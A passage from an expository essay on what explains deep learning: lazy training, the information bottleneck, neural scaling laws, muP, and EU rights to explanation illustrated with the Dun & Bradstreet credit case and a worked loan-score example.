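Another way to simplify a network is to let the number of hidden units, n, go to infinity. Suppose the output is the sum of all the units' contributions divided by √n, which keeps it at a reasonable size when the weights are random. To change the output by 1, training needs to change each unit's contribution by only 1/√n, because n such changes add up to √n, which is then divided by √n. With 10,000 units, each contribution has to change by about 0.01, and with a million units, by 0.001. In the limit, training can change the output by the required amount while each weight hardly moves.

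Theorists call this "lazy" training. It makes the network much easier to analyse, because the output's sensitivity to each weight stays fixed. The similarities in Domingos's kernel formula then stay constant during training, and for least-squares training the finished network is an ordinary kernel machine. Theorists can accurately predict its error on new data and work out how the architecture affects which functions it learns easily. Such networks also reproduce double descent.

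But the activations in the hidden layers barely change either, so the network never learns new features and can't help explain why image classifiers develop edge detectors, or why the modular-addition networks arranged numbers on circles. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* adds that lazy networks often need more training examples than real ones, which can learn the features that matter for a task.

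The scale of the output causes this, not infinite width. If we divide the sum by n instead of √n, each unit has to change by about 1, and even an infinitely wide network learns features. Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues showed in 2019 that scale has the same effect in finite networks. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by a small number, the network's weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three units. The weights barely moved when the multiplier was 300 times as large, although the loss still fell.

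An idealisation in physics can be harmless for one question and make another impossible to answer. If we ignore friction, we can calculate fairly accurately how fast a sledge goes down an icy slope, but we can't explain why a parked car stays on a hill, because friction holds it there. A deep linear network leaves out ReLU but keeps the multiplication of layers that makes it learn in stages, so the omission does little harm to an explanation of that learning. The same omission makes the network useless for explaining how a network computes exclusive-or. Lazy training leaves out changes in the features, so it can't explain where features come from. It may be a harmless simplification for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model, because there is recent evidence that fine-tuning is nearly lazy.

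### Does compression cause generalisation?

The information bottleneck theory proposes a cause of generalisation in real networks. It uses mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about another. If there are 4,096 equally likely inputs and a layer responds differently to each, its activations reveal all 12 bits needed to identify the input. If exactly two inputs share each response, the activations reveal 11 bits.

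In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported that training has a short fitting phase, in which the layers gain information about the right label, and a much longer compression phase, in which they lose information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this loss to random fluctuations in the training steps, and proposed that it makes networks generalise, because a network that discards irrelevant details can't rely on them. If this account were right, it would be a how-actually explanation, since it concerns what happens during ordinary training.

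Their network used tanh units, which squeeze any number into the range from −1 to 1. In 2018, Andrew Saxe and new coauthors repeated the experiment with ReLU units. The new network classified about as well but had no compression phase. They argued that the original compression came from the tanh units, whose outputs pile up near −1 and 1 as the weights grow.

Removing the supposed cause and checking whether the effect remains is a simple and powerful test of an explanation. The network still generalised without compression, so compression isn't necessary for generalisation. It could still help networks with tanh units generalise, if there is more than one way to do so, but then it wouldn't be the general explanation that the theory was supposed to provide.

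The test depends on how mutual information is measured, however, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics had measured it incorrectly. They presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe's team tried two other ways of measuring mutual information and still found no compression.

The measurements were difficult because researchers had to divide the range of each unit's output into bins and count outputs in the same bin as equal. With 30 bins between −1 and 1, outputs of 0.951 and 0.962 fall into the same bin, so some information seems to be lost. With 256 bins, they fall into different bins and no information seems to be lost, even though the network is the same. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) explains that with unlimited precision, a network of tanh units without added noise never loses any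 information about its input. The mutual information is constant or infinite throughout training, so the reported rises and falls can't be changes in it. They reflect clustering, as inputs with the same label produce increasingly similar activations during training.

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, avoided the measurement problem by training networks whose units can output only 256 values, which let them calculate the mutual information exactly. On the original task, the output layer compressed with both tanh and ReLU units. The last hidden layer also compressed with tanh units, so the original finding wasn't just an artefact of binning, but no hidden layer compressed with ReLU units.

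They also trained ReLU networks to recognise handwritten digits. One network, which had a layer of only two units, compressed slightly and classified about 90 percent of the digits correctly. Wider networks classified more than 95 percent correctly, and the mutual information in their hidden layers stayed at its maximum, meaning they did not compress. If compression were the main cause of good performance, one would expect the opposite. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the narrow layer also limited what the first network could compute.

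Some results support the theory. Marylou Gabrié and colleagues found in 2019 that ReLU networks can compress if part of the input is irrelevant to the task. In 2023, Kristoffer Wickstrøm and colleagues reported both phases in a 16-layer image classifier. These results show that compression isn't restricted to tanh units, but they don't show that it helped the networks generalise.

*Justices for Information Bottleneck Theory* (Cao, Khan and colleagues, 2023) defends the theory in another way. According to the theory, a network minimises I(X,Z) − βI(Y,Z), where I(X,Z) is the information that a layer Z has about the input, I(Y,Z) is its information about the label, and β sets their relative importance. Cao and colleagues add and subtract the same term and regroup the result so that I(X,Z) is multiplied by 1 − β. They conclude that if β is above 1, the objective favours increasing the layer's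 information about the input. On this reading, the theory is compatible both with networks that compress and with networks that don't. But adding and subtracting the same term doesn't change what the network minimises. And if the theory fits both outcomes, it has become too easy to vary, in David Deutsch's terms, and compression can no longer be its explanation of why networks generalise.

More recent work has turned to quantities that are easier to measure. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how well a layer's input can be reconstructed from its output in nine image classifiers. Reconstruction was generally harder in deeper layers, but it depended more consistently on how much smaller a layer's output was than its input. They also compared each trained layer with a random layer of the same shape and found that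 the effect of training differed between architectures. Some information loss therefore comes from the architecture and would occur without training. They did not follow networks through training, so they did not test whether it includes a compression phase.

As an explanation of generalisation, the clustering that Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe has held up better than compression in experiments that removed the clustering. Göring and colleagues trained six-layer networks to read house numbers in photographs, and discouraged clustering by penalising the networks for giving similar activations to images of the same digit. With each of four types of unit, the networks still got almost all training images right, but their accuracy on new images fell towards the 10 percent expected from guessing. Göring and colleagues conclude that this clustering is a cause of generalisation.

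The penalty changed every hidden layer, so it may have harmed the network in other ways too. The explanation may also be circular, because Göring and colleagues measure clustering by whether new images land near training images of the right class, and a network that achieves this is already close to classifying new images correctly. They leave open how gradient descent builds such clusters, so we still don't know why the clusters include images that the network has never seen.

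## Does a law that predicts how networks behave also explain it?

Nobody can fully explain why gradient descent produces networks that generalise, but engineers can often predict how well the next network will perform. They use neural scaling laws, which are formulas for how a network's loss falls with more data, weights or computation.

### A forecast from three training runs

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average of ln(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 20. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, the basic scaling law is

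L(C) = L∞ + A/C^α

where C can be the amount of data, the size of the model or the amount of computation. L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, and the exponent α determines how fast the rest of the loss shrinks.

Suppose a company trains a model on 1, 8 and 64 billion tokens and measures losses of 3, 2.5 and 2.25. The second drop is half the first. If the drops keep halving, another eightfold increase in data will lower the loss by 0.125, to 2.125. In the formula, L∞ is 2, A is 1 and α is 1/3. We used the three runs to choose three constants, so only a fourth run would test the law.

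The forecast helps the company decide whether to pay for 512 billion tokens. By Woodward's standard the law also explains a little, because we can use it to answer what-if questions. For example, the third model beat the second because it had more data. But the law doesn't explain why the exponent is 1/3 rather than 1/10. If it were 1/10, halving the reducible loss would take 1,024 times as much data instead of 8 times. We also can't tell from the law where the pattern will end. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats scaling laws as local empirical models because the exponent can change from one range to another.

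In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that the standard law mispredicts the loss of models trained on very little or very much data for their size. They attribute this to its assumption that size and data affect the loss independently. Adding one exponent for the interaction made the errors 1.5 to 3 times smaller, but the better fit still doesn't explain where the exponents come from.

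### What Newton added to Kepler

Kepler found that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, so its year should last √(5.2³) = 11.9 Earth years, which it does. Kepler's law doesn't explain why the exponents are 2 and 3.

Newton could derive them. For a circular orbit of radius a and period T around a mass M, gravity has to supply exactly the acceleration that keeps the planet on its circle:

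GM/a² = 4π²a/T², so T² = 4π²a³/(GM)

The exponents now follow from gravity weakening with the square of the distance. If it weakened with the cube, T² would be proportional to a⁴. The formula also covers cases that Kepler's data did not. Around a star with four times the sun's mass, a planet at the same distance would have a year half as long. And because planets also attract each other, Newton's theory implies that Kepler's law is only approximately true.

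Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that the gravity we feel on the ground also holds the Moon in orbit, and that few theories in deep learning apply so broadly. Nguyen counts scaling laws among the exceptions because they hold over many orders of magnitude. But extending a scaling law to larger scales is more like applying Kepler's law to a more distant planet than like discovering what planets and falling apples have in common.

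*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites the laws of Kepler, Boyle, Hooke and Ohm as encouraging precedents, because they also began as regularities and were explained later. The list omits failures such as the formula for the planets' distances from the Sun that Johann Titius and Johann Bode popularised in the 18th century. The formula fitted Uranus, which astronomers discovered afterwards, but it put Neptune almost 30 percent too far out, and no accepted theory explains why it worked for the other planets. A successful prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation exists.

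### Skills in order of frequency

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a language model learns many separate skills, starting with those it needs most often. Suppose the i-th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, and a model has room for m skills. Its loss then comes from the skills it lacks, whose combined frequency is roughly proportional to

1/m^(α − 1)

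If α is 2, doubling the capacity halves the loss. The exponent of the scaling law comes from the statistics of the data, so if the frequencies don't follow a power law, the loss shouldn't either.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested this idea with small networks trained to compress and reconstruct a long list of features. They used weight decay to make the networks store only the most frequent features. The loss then followed a power law only if the frequencies did, and the exponent was close to α − 1.

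The idea is harder to apply to large language models because nobody has a list of their skills. Liu and colleagues found that token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1. If skills were distributed like tokens, the predicted exponent would be close to zero, and making models larger would hardly improve them. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) avoid having to list skills by studying a model that predicts each token from the one before it. They derived curves from the model's width, its vocabulary size and the exponent of the word frequencies, and these curves closely matched experiments on real text. This is good evidence that word frequencies can produce a scaling law, but the model is far simpler than a chatbot.

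### More features than dimensions

Liu and colleagues think that large language models represent even rare features by fitting more features into a layer than it has units, which researchers call superposition. A layer with m units can have at most m directions at right angles to each other, yet a model with a few thousand units per layer has to represent more than 50,000 tokens. So the directions overlap, and each active feature slightly disturbs the others.

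The squares of the m coordinates of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, so their average is 1/m. The average squared overlap between two random directions is therefore also 1/m. If the loss comes from these overlaps, doubling a layer's width halves the loss, largely regardless of how frequent the features are. In the small networks, this held until α reached about 1.5. Above that, the exponent depended on the frequencies again.

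Liu and colleagues then fitted data from four families of language models with between 100 million and 70 billion weights. The loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. The squared overlaps between the directions for tokens were also roughly proportional to 1/m, but this check is weak because random directions in an untrained model would give the same result.

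Superposition isn't the only possible explanation for the exponent either. Liu and colleagues mention another theory that predicts a loss proportional to 1/m. In that theory, many parts of a network do the same job and their errors average out, although it mainly applies to networks that are large for their task. Wider models are also usually deeper, so the fit can't separate the effects of width and depth.

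*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) grades claims about features. Its top grade, mechanistic faithfulness, requires an account to correctly predict the effects of changes that were not used to fit it. Liu and colleagues came close to this standard in the small networks, where they used weight decay to change the amount of superposition, and the scaling changed as their account implied. For the large models, they only compared existing networks.

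### How far back a model can look

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive the exponent for data from two measurable properties of a text. Their argument has four steps:

1. Tokens that are n places apart are correlated, but the correlation weakens as 1/n^β.
2. A sample of P tokens contains random fluctuations of about 1/√P, which hide any weaker correlation. A model can therefore only learn to use tokens up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)).
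3. Seeing n previous tokens leaves some uncertainty about the next one. The part that more context could remove shrinks as 1/n^γ.
4. Putting these together, the reducible loss shrinks as 1/P^(γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325. A model needs 2^1.76 = 3.4 times as much text to look back twice as far, which lowers the reducible loss by 20 percent. The predicted exponent is 0.325/1.76 = 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for a collection of Wikipedia articles.

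Both predictions agreed with the losses of networks that Cagnetta and colleagues trained from scratch. In a more detailed test, they plotted a separate loss curve for each context length. When they rescaled the curves using β and γ, the curves coincided, as the theory predicted.

This is the closest of these attempts to what Newton did, because the exponent follows from other quantities and we know what would change it. But Cagnetta and colleagues couldn't count long contexts directly, so they estimated γ from the losses of trained networks, although several types of network gave similar values. The models in these experiments could also use only a few tens of tokens of context, while commercial models can take in more than 100,000.

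The derivation also assumes that a network quickly learns to use all the context within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues usefully predict where the law should break down. They expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, which should therefore improve more slowly.

### One third, whatever the data

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents hardly depend on the data at all. They write the loss as

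L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

where τ is training time, m is width and ℓ is the number of layers. Changing the data changes the constants c₁, c₂ and c₃, but not the exponents.

They attribute the one third to softmax, the operation that turns a model's scores for possible tokens into probabilities. A simplified calculation shows how this could work. If the loss is c/s, where s is the size of the scores, gradient descent raises s at a rate of c/s². Then s³ grows in proportion to time τ, and the loss falls as 1/τ^(1/3). Learning slows down because the slope flattens as s grows, even if the data contain no power law. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) argues that softmax in the middle layers can produce the same exponent.

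The exponent for model size follows from those for width and depth. Doubling the width and depth gives the model about eight times as many weights and halves both errors, so the exponent is again 1/3. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes about eight times as many weights and eight times as much data, or about 64 times the computation.

The formula fits several families of models. For Chinchilla, a set of DeepMind training runs, the original estimate of the data exponent was 0.28, and a later analysis of the same runs gave 0.37. One third lies between these estimates, but they are too far apart to confirm an exact fraction. The explanation of the depth term is also incomplete. It relies on many layers doing similar work and averaging out their errors, but *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) notes that the earlier work didn't explain why the layers are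 so similar.

Cagnetta and colleagues predict an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, whereas Liu and Gore predict 0.33. Liu and Gore suggest that both may be right, at different stages of training. The data would determine the exponent early, while the model's predictions are still vague, and softmax would determine it later, when the model has become confident.

The two accounts also have different implications for a company that has run out of new text. According to Liu and Gore, improvement depends on the number of training steps, so the company could keep improving its model by reusing old text, provided the text is varied enough. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, the company needs new text, because training on the same text again doesn't make its faint correlations any clearer. An experiment on reuse would therefore be more informative than another comparison of exponents.

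### A mechanics of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Jamie Simon and 13 co-authors call predicting exponents in advance a decisive test for any theory of scaling, and report that no theory yet passes it across realistic settings. They are still optimistic, because they see the beginnings of a theory they call "learning mechanics", which would describe how weights move during training much as physics describes how objects move. Their evidence is that theorists can solve simplified networks exactly, very large networks behave simply in certain limits, quantities such as the loss obey simple laws, the effects of many training settings can be separated, and different networks often end up with similar internal representations.

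One of the simple laws, which concerns sharpness, is already partly explained. Sharpness measures how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. If the loss along a weight w is ½hw², the sharpness is h, and a step of gradient descent with step size η changes w to (1 − ηh)w. The weight approaches the minimum only if h is below 2/η, which is 20 when η = 0.1. With h = 19, each step changes w to −0.9w, which is closer to the minimum, but with h = 21 it changes w to −1.1w, which is farther away.

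In experiments where each step used the whole dataset, the sharpness rose until it reached about 2/η and then stayed there. It stops rising because the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions, but theorists can't yet explain why it rises in realistic networks.

Simon and co-authors want learning mechanics to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. Kepler's law was mathematical, predictive and useful, so those three goals aren't enough to distinguish an explanation from a good tool. Newton's theory was also fundamental, because it derived the law from something deeper, and comprehensive, because it covered much more than planets. The goal of being intuitive matches Räz's requirement that people can grasp an explanation. Humility, meaning that a theory states where it stops working, is valuable in both tools and explanations.

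### Learning rates that carry over

A result that engineers already use shows that prediction and explanation don't always go together. The step size, or learning rate, has to be about right for training to work. Engineers find a good value by trial and error, but training a huge model dozens of times is too expensive, so they would like to find the value on a small model and reuse it on the large one.

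With the usual settings this fails, because the best learning rate falls as networks get wider. Suppose a unit adds up signals of size 1 from 100 other units, and one training step changes each weight by 0.01 in the same direction. The sum changes by 1. If the unit has 10,000 inputs instead, the same learning rate changes the sum by 100, so we have to lower the learning rate until each weight changes by only 0.0001.

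A set of rules called μP (maximal update parametrisation) makes such corrections throughout the network, so that its features change at a sensible rate at any width. In a 2022 test by Greg Yang and colleagues, transformers of different widths that used μP had nearly the same best learning rate before correction.

The theory behind μP describes infinitely wide networks, and doesn't determine how wide a real network must be before its best learning rate stops changing. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice* (2025) questions whether μP is what makes learning rates transfer between widths. Standard weight decay shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is a chosen constant, so lowering the learning rate also weakens the decay. With "independent" weight decay, the fraction doesn't depend on η. In longer training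 runs, learning rates transferred well with independent weight decay and poorly with the standard kind. The paper concludes that independent weight decay is a central mechanism of the transfer.

| Goal | Does learning-rate transfer meet it? |
|---|---|
| Fundamental | In part: theorists derived μP for infinite width |
| Mathematical | Yes |
| Predictive | Yes, with the right kind of weight decay |
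| Comprehensive | No: it concerns a few training settings |
| Intuitive | Yes, but the simple story may leave out an important cause |
| Useful | Yes: it saves expensive trial runs |
| Humble | In part: researchers are still finding its limits |

An engineer can follow the recipe to get a good learning rate without knowing which part makes it work, but needs the right explanation to change the recipe, for instance by dropping weight decay.

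### Is such a theory possible, and does anyone need it?

Simon and co-authors reply to the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory. They say that successful deep learning is recent, that experiments take few resources, and that other sciences took decades too. They admit that a theory of large language models is a long way off, but think that theories of small parts can help before then, as μP has. Some critics say that we need a theory of data instead. Simon and co-authors want both, and the work of Cagnetta and colleagues supports them because it relies on both the statistics of the text and an assumption about how networks learn.

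They also consider the objection that AI will understand itself before we do. They expect the breakthroughs to come from people working with AI, and argue that people need a theory they can follow to oversee AI systems. The forecast could easily be wrong, but the argument about oversight doesn't depend on it. If an AI system found a theory that predicted every exponent but nobody could understand, the theory would be predictive without being intuitive, and it would be little help to human overseers.

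Like Lillicrap and Kording, Nguyen thinks that what a trained network computes may have no short description. This matters less for learning mechanics, which aims to describe only averages over many weights and examples. Similarly, the motions of the individual molecules in a gas have no short description, but the gas's pressure obeys a simple law.

Nguyen also observes that scaling has reduced the need for explanations. Engineers used to need insight to design better algorithms, but now they can often get better results by using more data and computation. They can also measure performance on a benchmark and optimise it directly, without knowing why a change helped. But Nguyen thinks this approach falls short when the aim is to prevent catastrophic harm. For that, we would have to know whether a system will keep to its intended objectives in situations nobody has tested, which we can't learn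 from a forecast of its average loss.

### Physics and biology

Simon and co-authors suggest a division of labour in which learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability is its biology. They add a third level, a "psychology" of models' capabilities, goals and personalities.

Learning mechanics could hardly replace the biology. Our invented company can predict a loss of 2.125 without knowing how its model adds numbers or why it answers a riddle with "Simba". Liu and colleagues suspect that two models with the same loss could differ in how well they reason. Simon and co-authors accept that their theory would be too low-level to account for meaning by itself. They say engineers invented deep learning because nobody could write down a formula for distinguishing dogs from cats.

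Knowing a network's mechanisms can't replace a law that predicts its behaviour, either. Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism of their modular-addition network in detail and still couldn't predict when it would start to generalise. The company couldn't use a catalogue of such mechanisms to predict how much it would gain from eight times as much text. It would also need to know how often each mechanism is useful and in what order training produces them, which is roughly what the theory of Michaud and colleagues describes.

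Learning theory and interpretability research have already relied on each other. Morwani and colleagues could ask why training favours units with a single frequency only because others had found such units in trained networks. Liu and colleagues used superposition to explain scaling, and that idea also came from interpretability research. Interpretability researchers, in turn, often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, or that only a few features matter for any one input. They mostly support these assumptions with examples. With a theory of learning, they could predict which networks the assumptions hold in and which require a different account.

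## What does a person without mathematics need from an explanation?

Most people affected by a network's outputs can't read its formula and have no use for a scaling law. In the European Union, some of them have a legal right to an explanation, so judges have had to decide what counts as one.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone company in Austria refused to give a woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract for 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, had scored her automatically and found her not creditworthy. CK asked for an explanation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The firm told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data. It also sent her a score, which showed that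 her credit standing was very good.

In 2019 an Austrian court found that the firm had broken the law. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK had already received enough information. She went to court again, and the new court asked an expert what the firm should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data the firm had used, the mathematical formula, and the value CK had received for each factor. The expert also wanted CK to get a list of other scores from the same period so she could check whether the firm was telling the truth.

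The Austrian court asked the EU's highest court how much of this the law requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. But a firm can't refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that its calculations are complex.

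The Court based this on the purpose of the explanation. The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision and give their side, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. A billion-step trace would not help them do that, even if Erasmus and colleagues are right to call it an explanation. The Court's standard is closer to that of Páez, who wants to judge understanding by what people can do.

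The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. It left the Austrian judges to decide whether this would be enough for CK. It may not be, because the firm also has to explain why its actual assessment differed from the one it had sent her, and a list of changes that would have improved her score wouldn't explain that.

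### A second right, with a complicated date

The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to explanation. Under Article 86, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, they can demand one if a decision based on the output of a "high-risk" AI system significantly affects them in a way that they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include credit scoring. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the right that CK relied on, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing, Article 86 also applies when a bank clerk makes the decision after looking at a score.

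Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, and for credit scoring these rules now start on 2 December 2027. The postponement doesn't affect Article 86, which is in the Act's ninth chapter, because it covers only three sections of the third. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, also takes the August date to hold for every remaining provision that the EU didn't postpone.

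The right may have little practical effect until the end of 2027. The rule that classifies credit-scoring systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that Article 86 doesn't yet cover any system. The amended Act also largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For now, an applicant whom a computer has turned down has a stronger case under the GDPR.

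### One refusal, explained four ways

Suppose an applicant called Mira asks a bank for a loan, and the bank's network calculates

score = 50 + 10m − 12k − 5·max(0, 4 − t) − 3d

Here m is her monthly income in thousands of euros, k is the number of payments she missed in the past year, t is the number of years she has lived at her address, and d is the percentage of people in her district who have defaulted on a loan. The bank lends if the score is at least 40. Mira earns 2,400 euros, missed one payment, moved house a year ago, and lives in a district where 6 percent have defaulted. Her score is 50 + 24 − 12 − 15 − 18 = 29, so the bank refuses.

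The bank could send her **the formula**. She could then work out what would have happened with any other figures. Räz points out that someone who grasps a whole function doesn't need separate counterfactual explanations, because they all follow from it. A patient person could work through this formula with a calculator. If the network had a thousand units like the one for time at her address, the formula would be useless to her, while the other three explanations needn't get any longer. Even the short formula doesn't explain why the bank counts her neighbours' defaults against her.

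Ranked factors are easier to read, but the ranking depends on what the bank compares her with. The bank could compare her with a typical successful applicant, who earns 3,000 euros, has missed no payments, has lived at the same address for six years, and comes from a district with a default rate of 5 percent. Or it could list the points that the formula takes off.

| Factor | Compared with a typical successful applicant | Points taken off |
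|---|---|---|
| Time at address | −15 | −15 |
| Missed payment | −12 | −12 |
| Income | −6 | none |
| District | −3 | −18 |

Mira's district is the least important factor in one column and the most important in the other, and both columns are correct. She can see from either ranking which facts to check first, but she can't tell from the ranking alone how much would have to change for the bank to accept her.

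**Counterfactual explanations** fill that gap. The bank would have accepted her if any one of these had been true:

- she had missed no payments (score 41)
- she had earned 3,500 euros a month (score 40)
- she had lived at her address for 3.2 years (score 40)
- she had lived in a district with a default rate of 2 percent (score 41)

Now she has something to aim for, but the last item is bad advice. If she moved to that district, she would gain 12 points for the lower default rate and lose 5 because she would be new at her address. Her score would be 36, and the bank would refuse her again. The item is true if only her district changes, but she can't move there without also becoming new at her address.

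Finally, the bank could give her **a plain account of the procedure**: "Our computer adds points for income and takes points off for missed payments in the past year, less than four years at the same address, and living in an area where many people have defaulted. You needed 40 points and got 29. We used an income of 2,400 euros, one missed payment, one year at your address, and a default rate of 6 percent." If she never missed a payment, she can see the mistake and have it corrected. She can also object to the use of her district, which she might not have known about. But she can't work out whether she lost one point or eighteen for her district, and she has to take the bank's word for all of it. The claim about "equal weighting" that CK received was also this kind of account.

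The plain account and the list of counterfactuals together probably come closest to what the Court wants. The person has to be able to understand which of their data the firm used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how the firm used them. If the bank told Mira only about the missed payment, she would not learn that her address mattered.

None of the four explanations covers the choice of what the network should predict. Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, imagines Nora, a competent job applicant whom an algorithm rejects. The company loses money when employees leave, so its engineers have defined a good employee as one who stays for a long time. If Nora hears that Aron, who has a very similar CV, got the job because he had stayed longer in earlier jobs, she has a counterfactual explanation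 of sorts. But she still doesn't know that somebody chose length of stay as the goal, and that choice may be what she would most like to dispute. Likewise, Mira's bank may have trained its network to predict either late payments or actual losses, and somebody who pays late but always pays in the end would do much better if the network predicted losses.

Kasirzadeh argues that a full answer to "Why was Nora rejected?" needs five kinds of information: which of her features caused the rejection, which were merely correlated with it, which statistical assumptions and goals shaped the training, what part the training data played, and which facts about her the algorithm could measure. It would be hard to give Nora all of this concisely. But the definition of a good employee fits into one sentence, so lack of space is a poor reason for a company to leave it out.

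### Someone else may need the formula

Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, doubt that the Court helped consumers. They accept that most people can't read a complex formula, but people could take it to an expert. Mathematical methods can condense a network into something that a layperson, or at least a specialist, can follow, but an outsider can't use them without the formula. They fear that if outsiders can't get the formula, there will be no market for experts who audit scores and help people go to court.

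For example, an adviser who had Mira's formula could enter her details twice and change only the district. With her own district's default rate of 6 percent she gets 29 points, and with a rate of 2 percent she gets 41. So a person with the same income and payment record who lived a few streets away would have got the loan. That might be the start of a discrimination case. Mira couldn't make this comparison with the ranked factors or the plain account.

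They also worry that if only the bank can produce counterfactuals, it can choose the ones that make it look best. It could tell Mira that she would have got the loan if she hadn't missed a payment, which makes the refusal sound like her fault, and not mention that she would also have got it in a different district. Both statements are true, but the second is much more embarrassing for the bank. Without access to the model, she and her lawyer would have trouble noticing the omission. Langenbucher and Bauer therefore want a neutral intermediary, perhaps a public authority, to examine the model and write standardised explanations.

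The judgment may be less restrictive than they suggest. The Court ruled that merely sending a formula isn't enough, but it didn't rule that nobody may have it. If a firm says the information is a trade secret, it has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person gets to see. The Court also rejected an Austrian law that generally ruled out access when a trade secret was at stake. So a neutral body can already see the formula, but only in individual cases and after somebody has complained. More than five years passed between CK's first victory in court and the Court of Justice's ruling, and the case then went back to Vienna, a process few people would go through over a phone contract.

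Counterfactual explanations also protect trade secrets less well when the model is simple. According to Langenbucher and Bauer, one typically cannot reconstruct a whole system from explanations of single decisions. But if Mira knew the exact income, time at her address and district rate that would each have been just enough, she could calculate that their weights are in the ratio 10 to 5 to 3. A few such answers reveal very little about a network with thousands of weights.

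### Simplified accounts and their gaps

Räz sees a dilemma in giving laypeople a sketch of the expert's explanation that leaves out the details. The sketch can mislead them if nobody tells them where it departs from the full explanation, but telling them may cause the overload that the sketch was meant to prevent.

The bank could tell Mira, "You would have got the loan if you hadn't missed a payment." To avoid misleading her, it should add that this holds only for her present income, address and district, and that without the missed payment she would have been just one point above the limit. It should also tell her that she lost more points for her district than for the missed payment, and that the bank may change its limit before she applies again. If it also explained how each factor would change the result, it would have more or less written out the formula in words.

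Räz proposes giving people the sketch together with guidance from an expert, who explains the gaps that matter for what they want to do. If Mira is thinking of moving, she needs to know that she would lose points for being new at her address. If she suspects discrimination, she needs to know how many points she lost because of her district, and if she thinks the bank has confused her with someone else, she mainly needs to see the record of the missed payment. In each case she has to take in only one extra fact, because the expert has picked it for her.

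But as Räz says, this costs much more than sending everyone the same letter. No phone company will pay for an hour of expert advice about a contract worth 120 euros a year. A bank could get some of the benefit more cheaply by letting applicants enter different figures on a web page and see the result, provided the page reset the time at the address to zero whenever somebody tried a new district. The page wouldn't help people who don't know which question to ask.

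The expert needs access to the model, so Räz's proposal faces the problem that Langenbucher and Bauer describe. The proposal also applies his earlier point that someone who asks only about an output may need facts about how the model works internally. CK only wanted to know why she couldn't have the phone contract, but to answer her, somebody had to find out how the firm's procedure had produced one result for her and another for the phone company.

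Räz notes that philosophers of science have mostly studied the best explanations that science can offer to experts, but a layperson can ask the same question as an expert and need a different answer. Psychologists have studied laypeople more closely and found that people are often poor judges of whether they have understood something.

### Feeling that one understands

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. Some explanations were good, and others merely restated the finding in different words. Half of them also mentioned the brain in a way that was irrelevant to the argument. People rated how satisfying each explanation was, from −3 to 3. The 81 participants without any training in neuroscience gave these average ratings:

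| | Without neuroscience | With irrelevant neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Bad explanation | −0.73 | 0.16 |

They could tell good explanations from bad ones, but irrelevant sentences about neuroscience made the bad ones seem acceptable. These sentences also misled students on a neuroscience course, but not experts. Experts rated good explanations lower when they contained irrelevant neuroscience.

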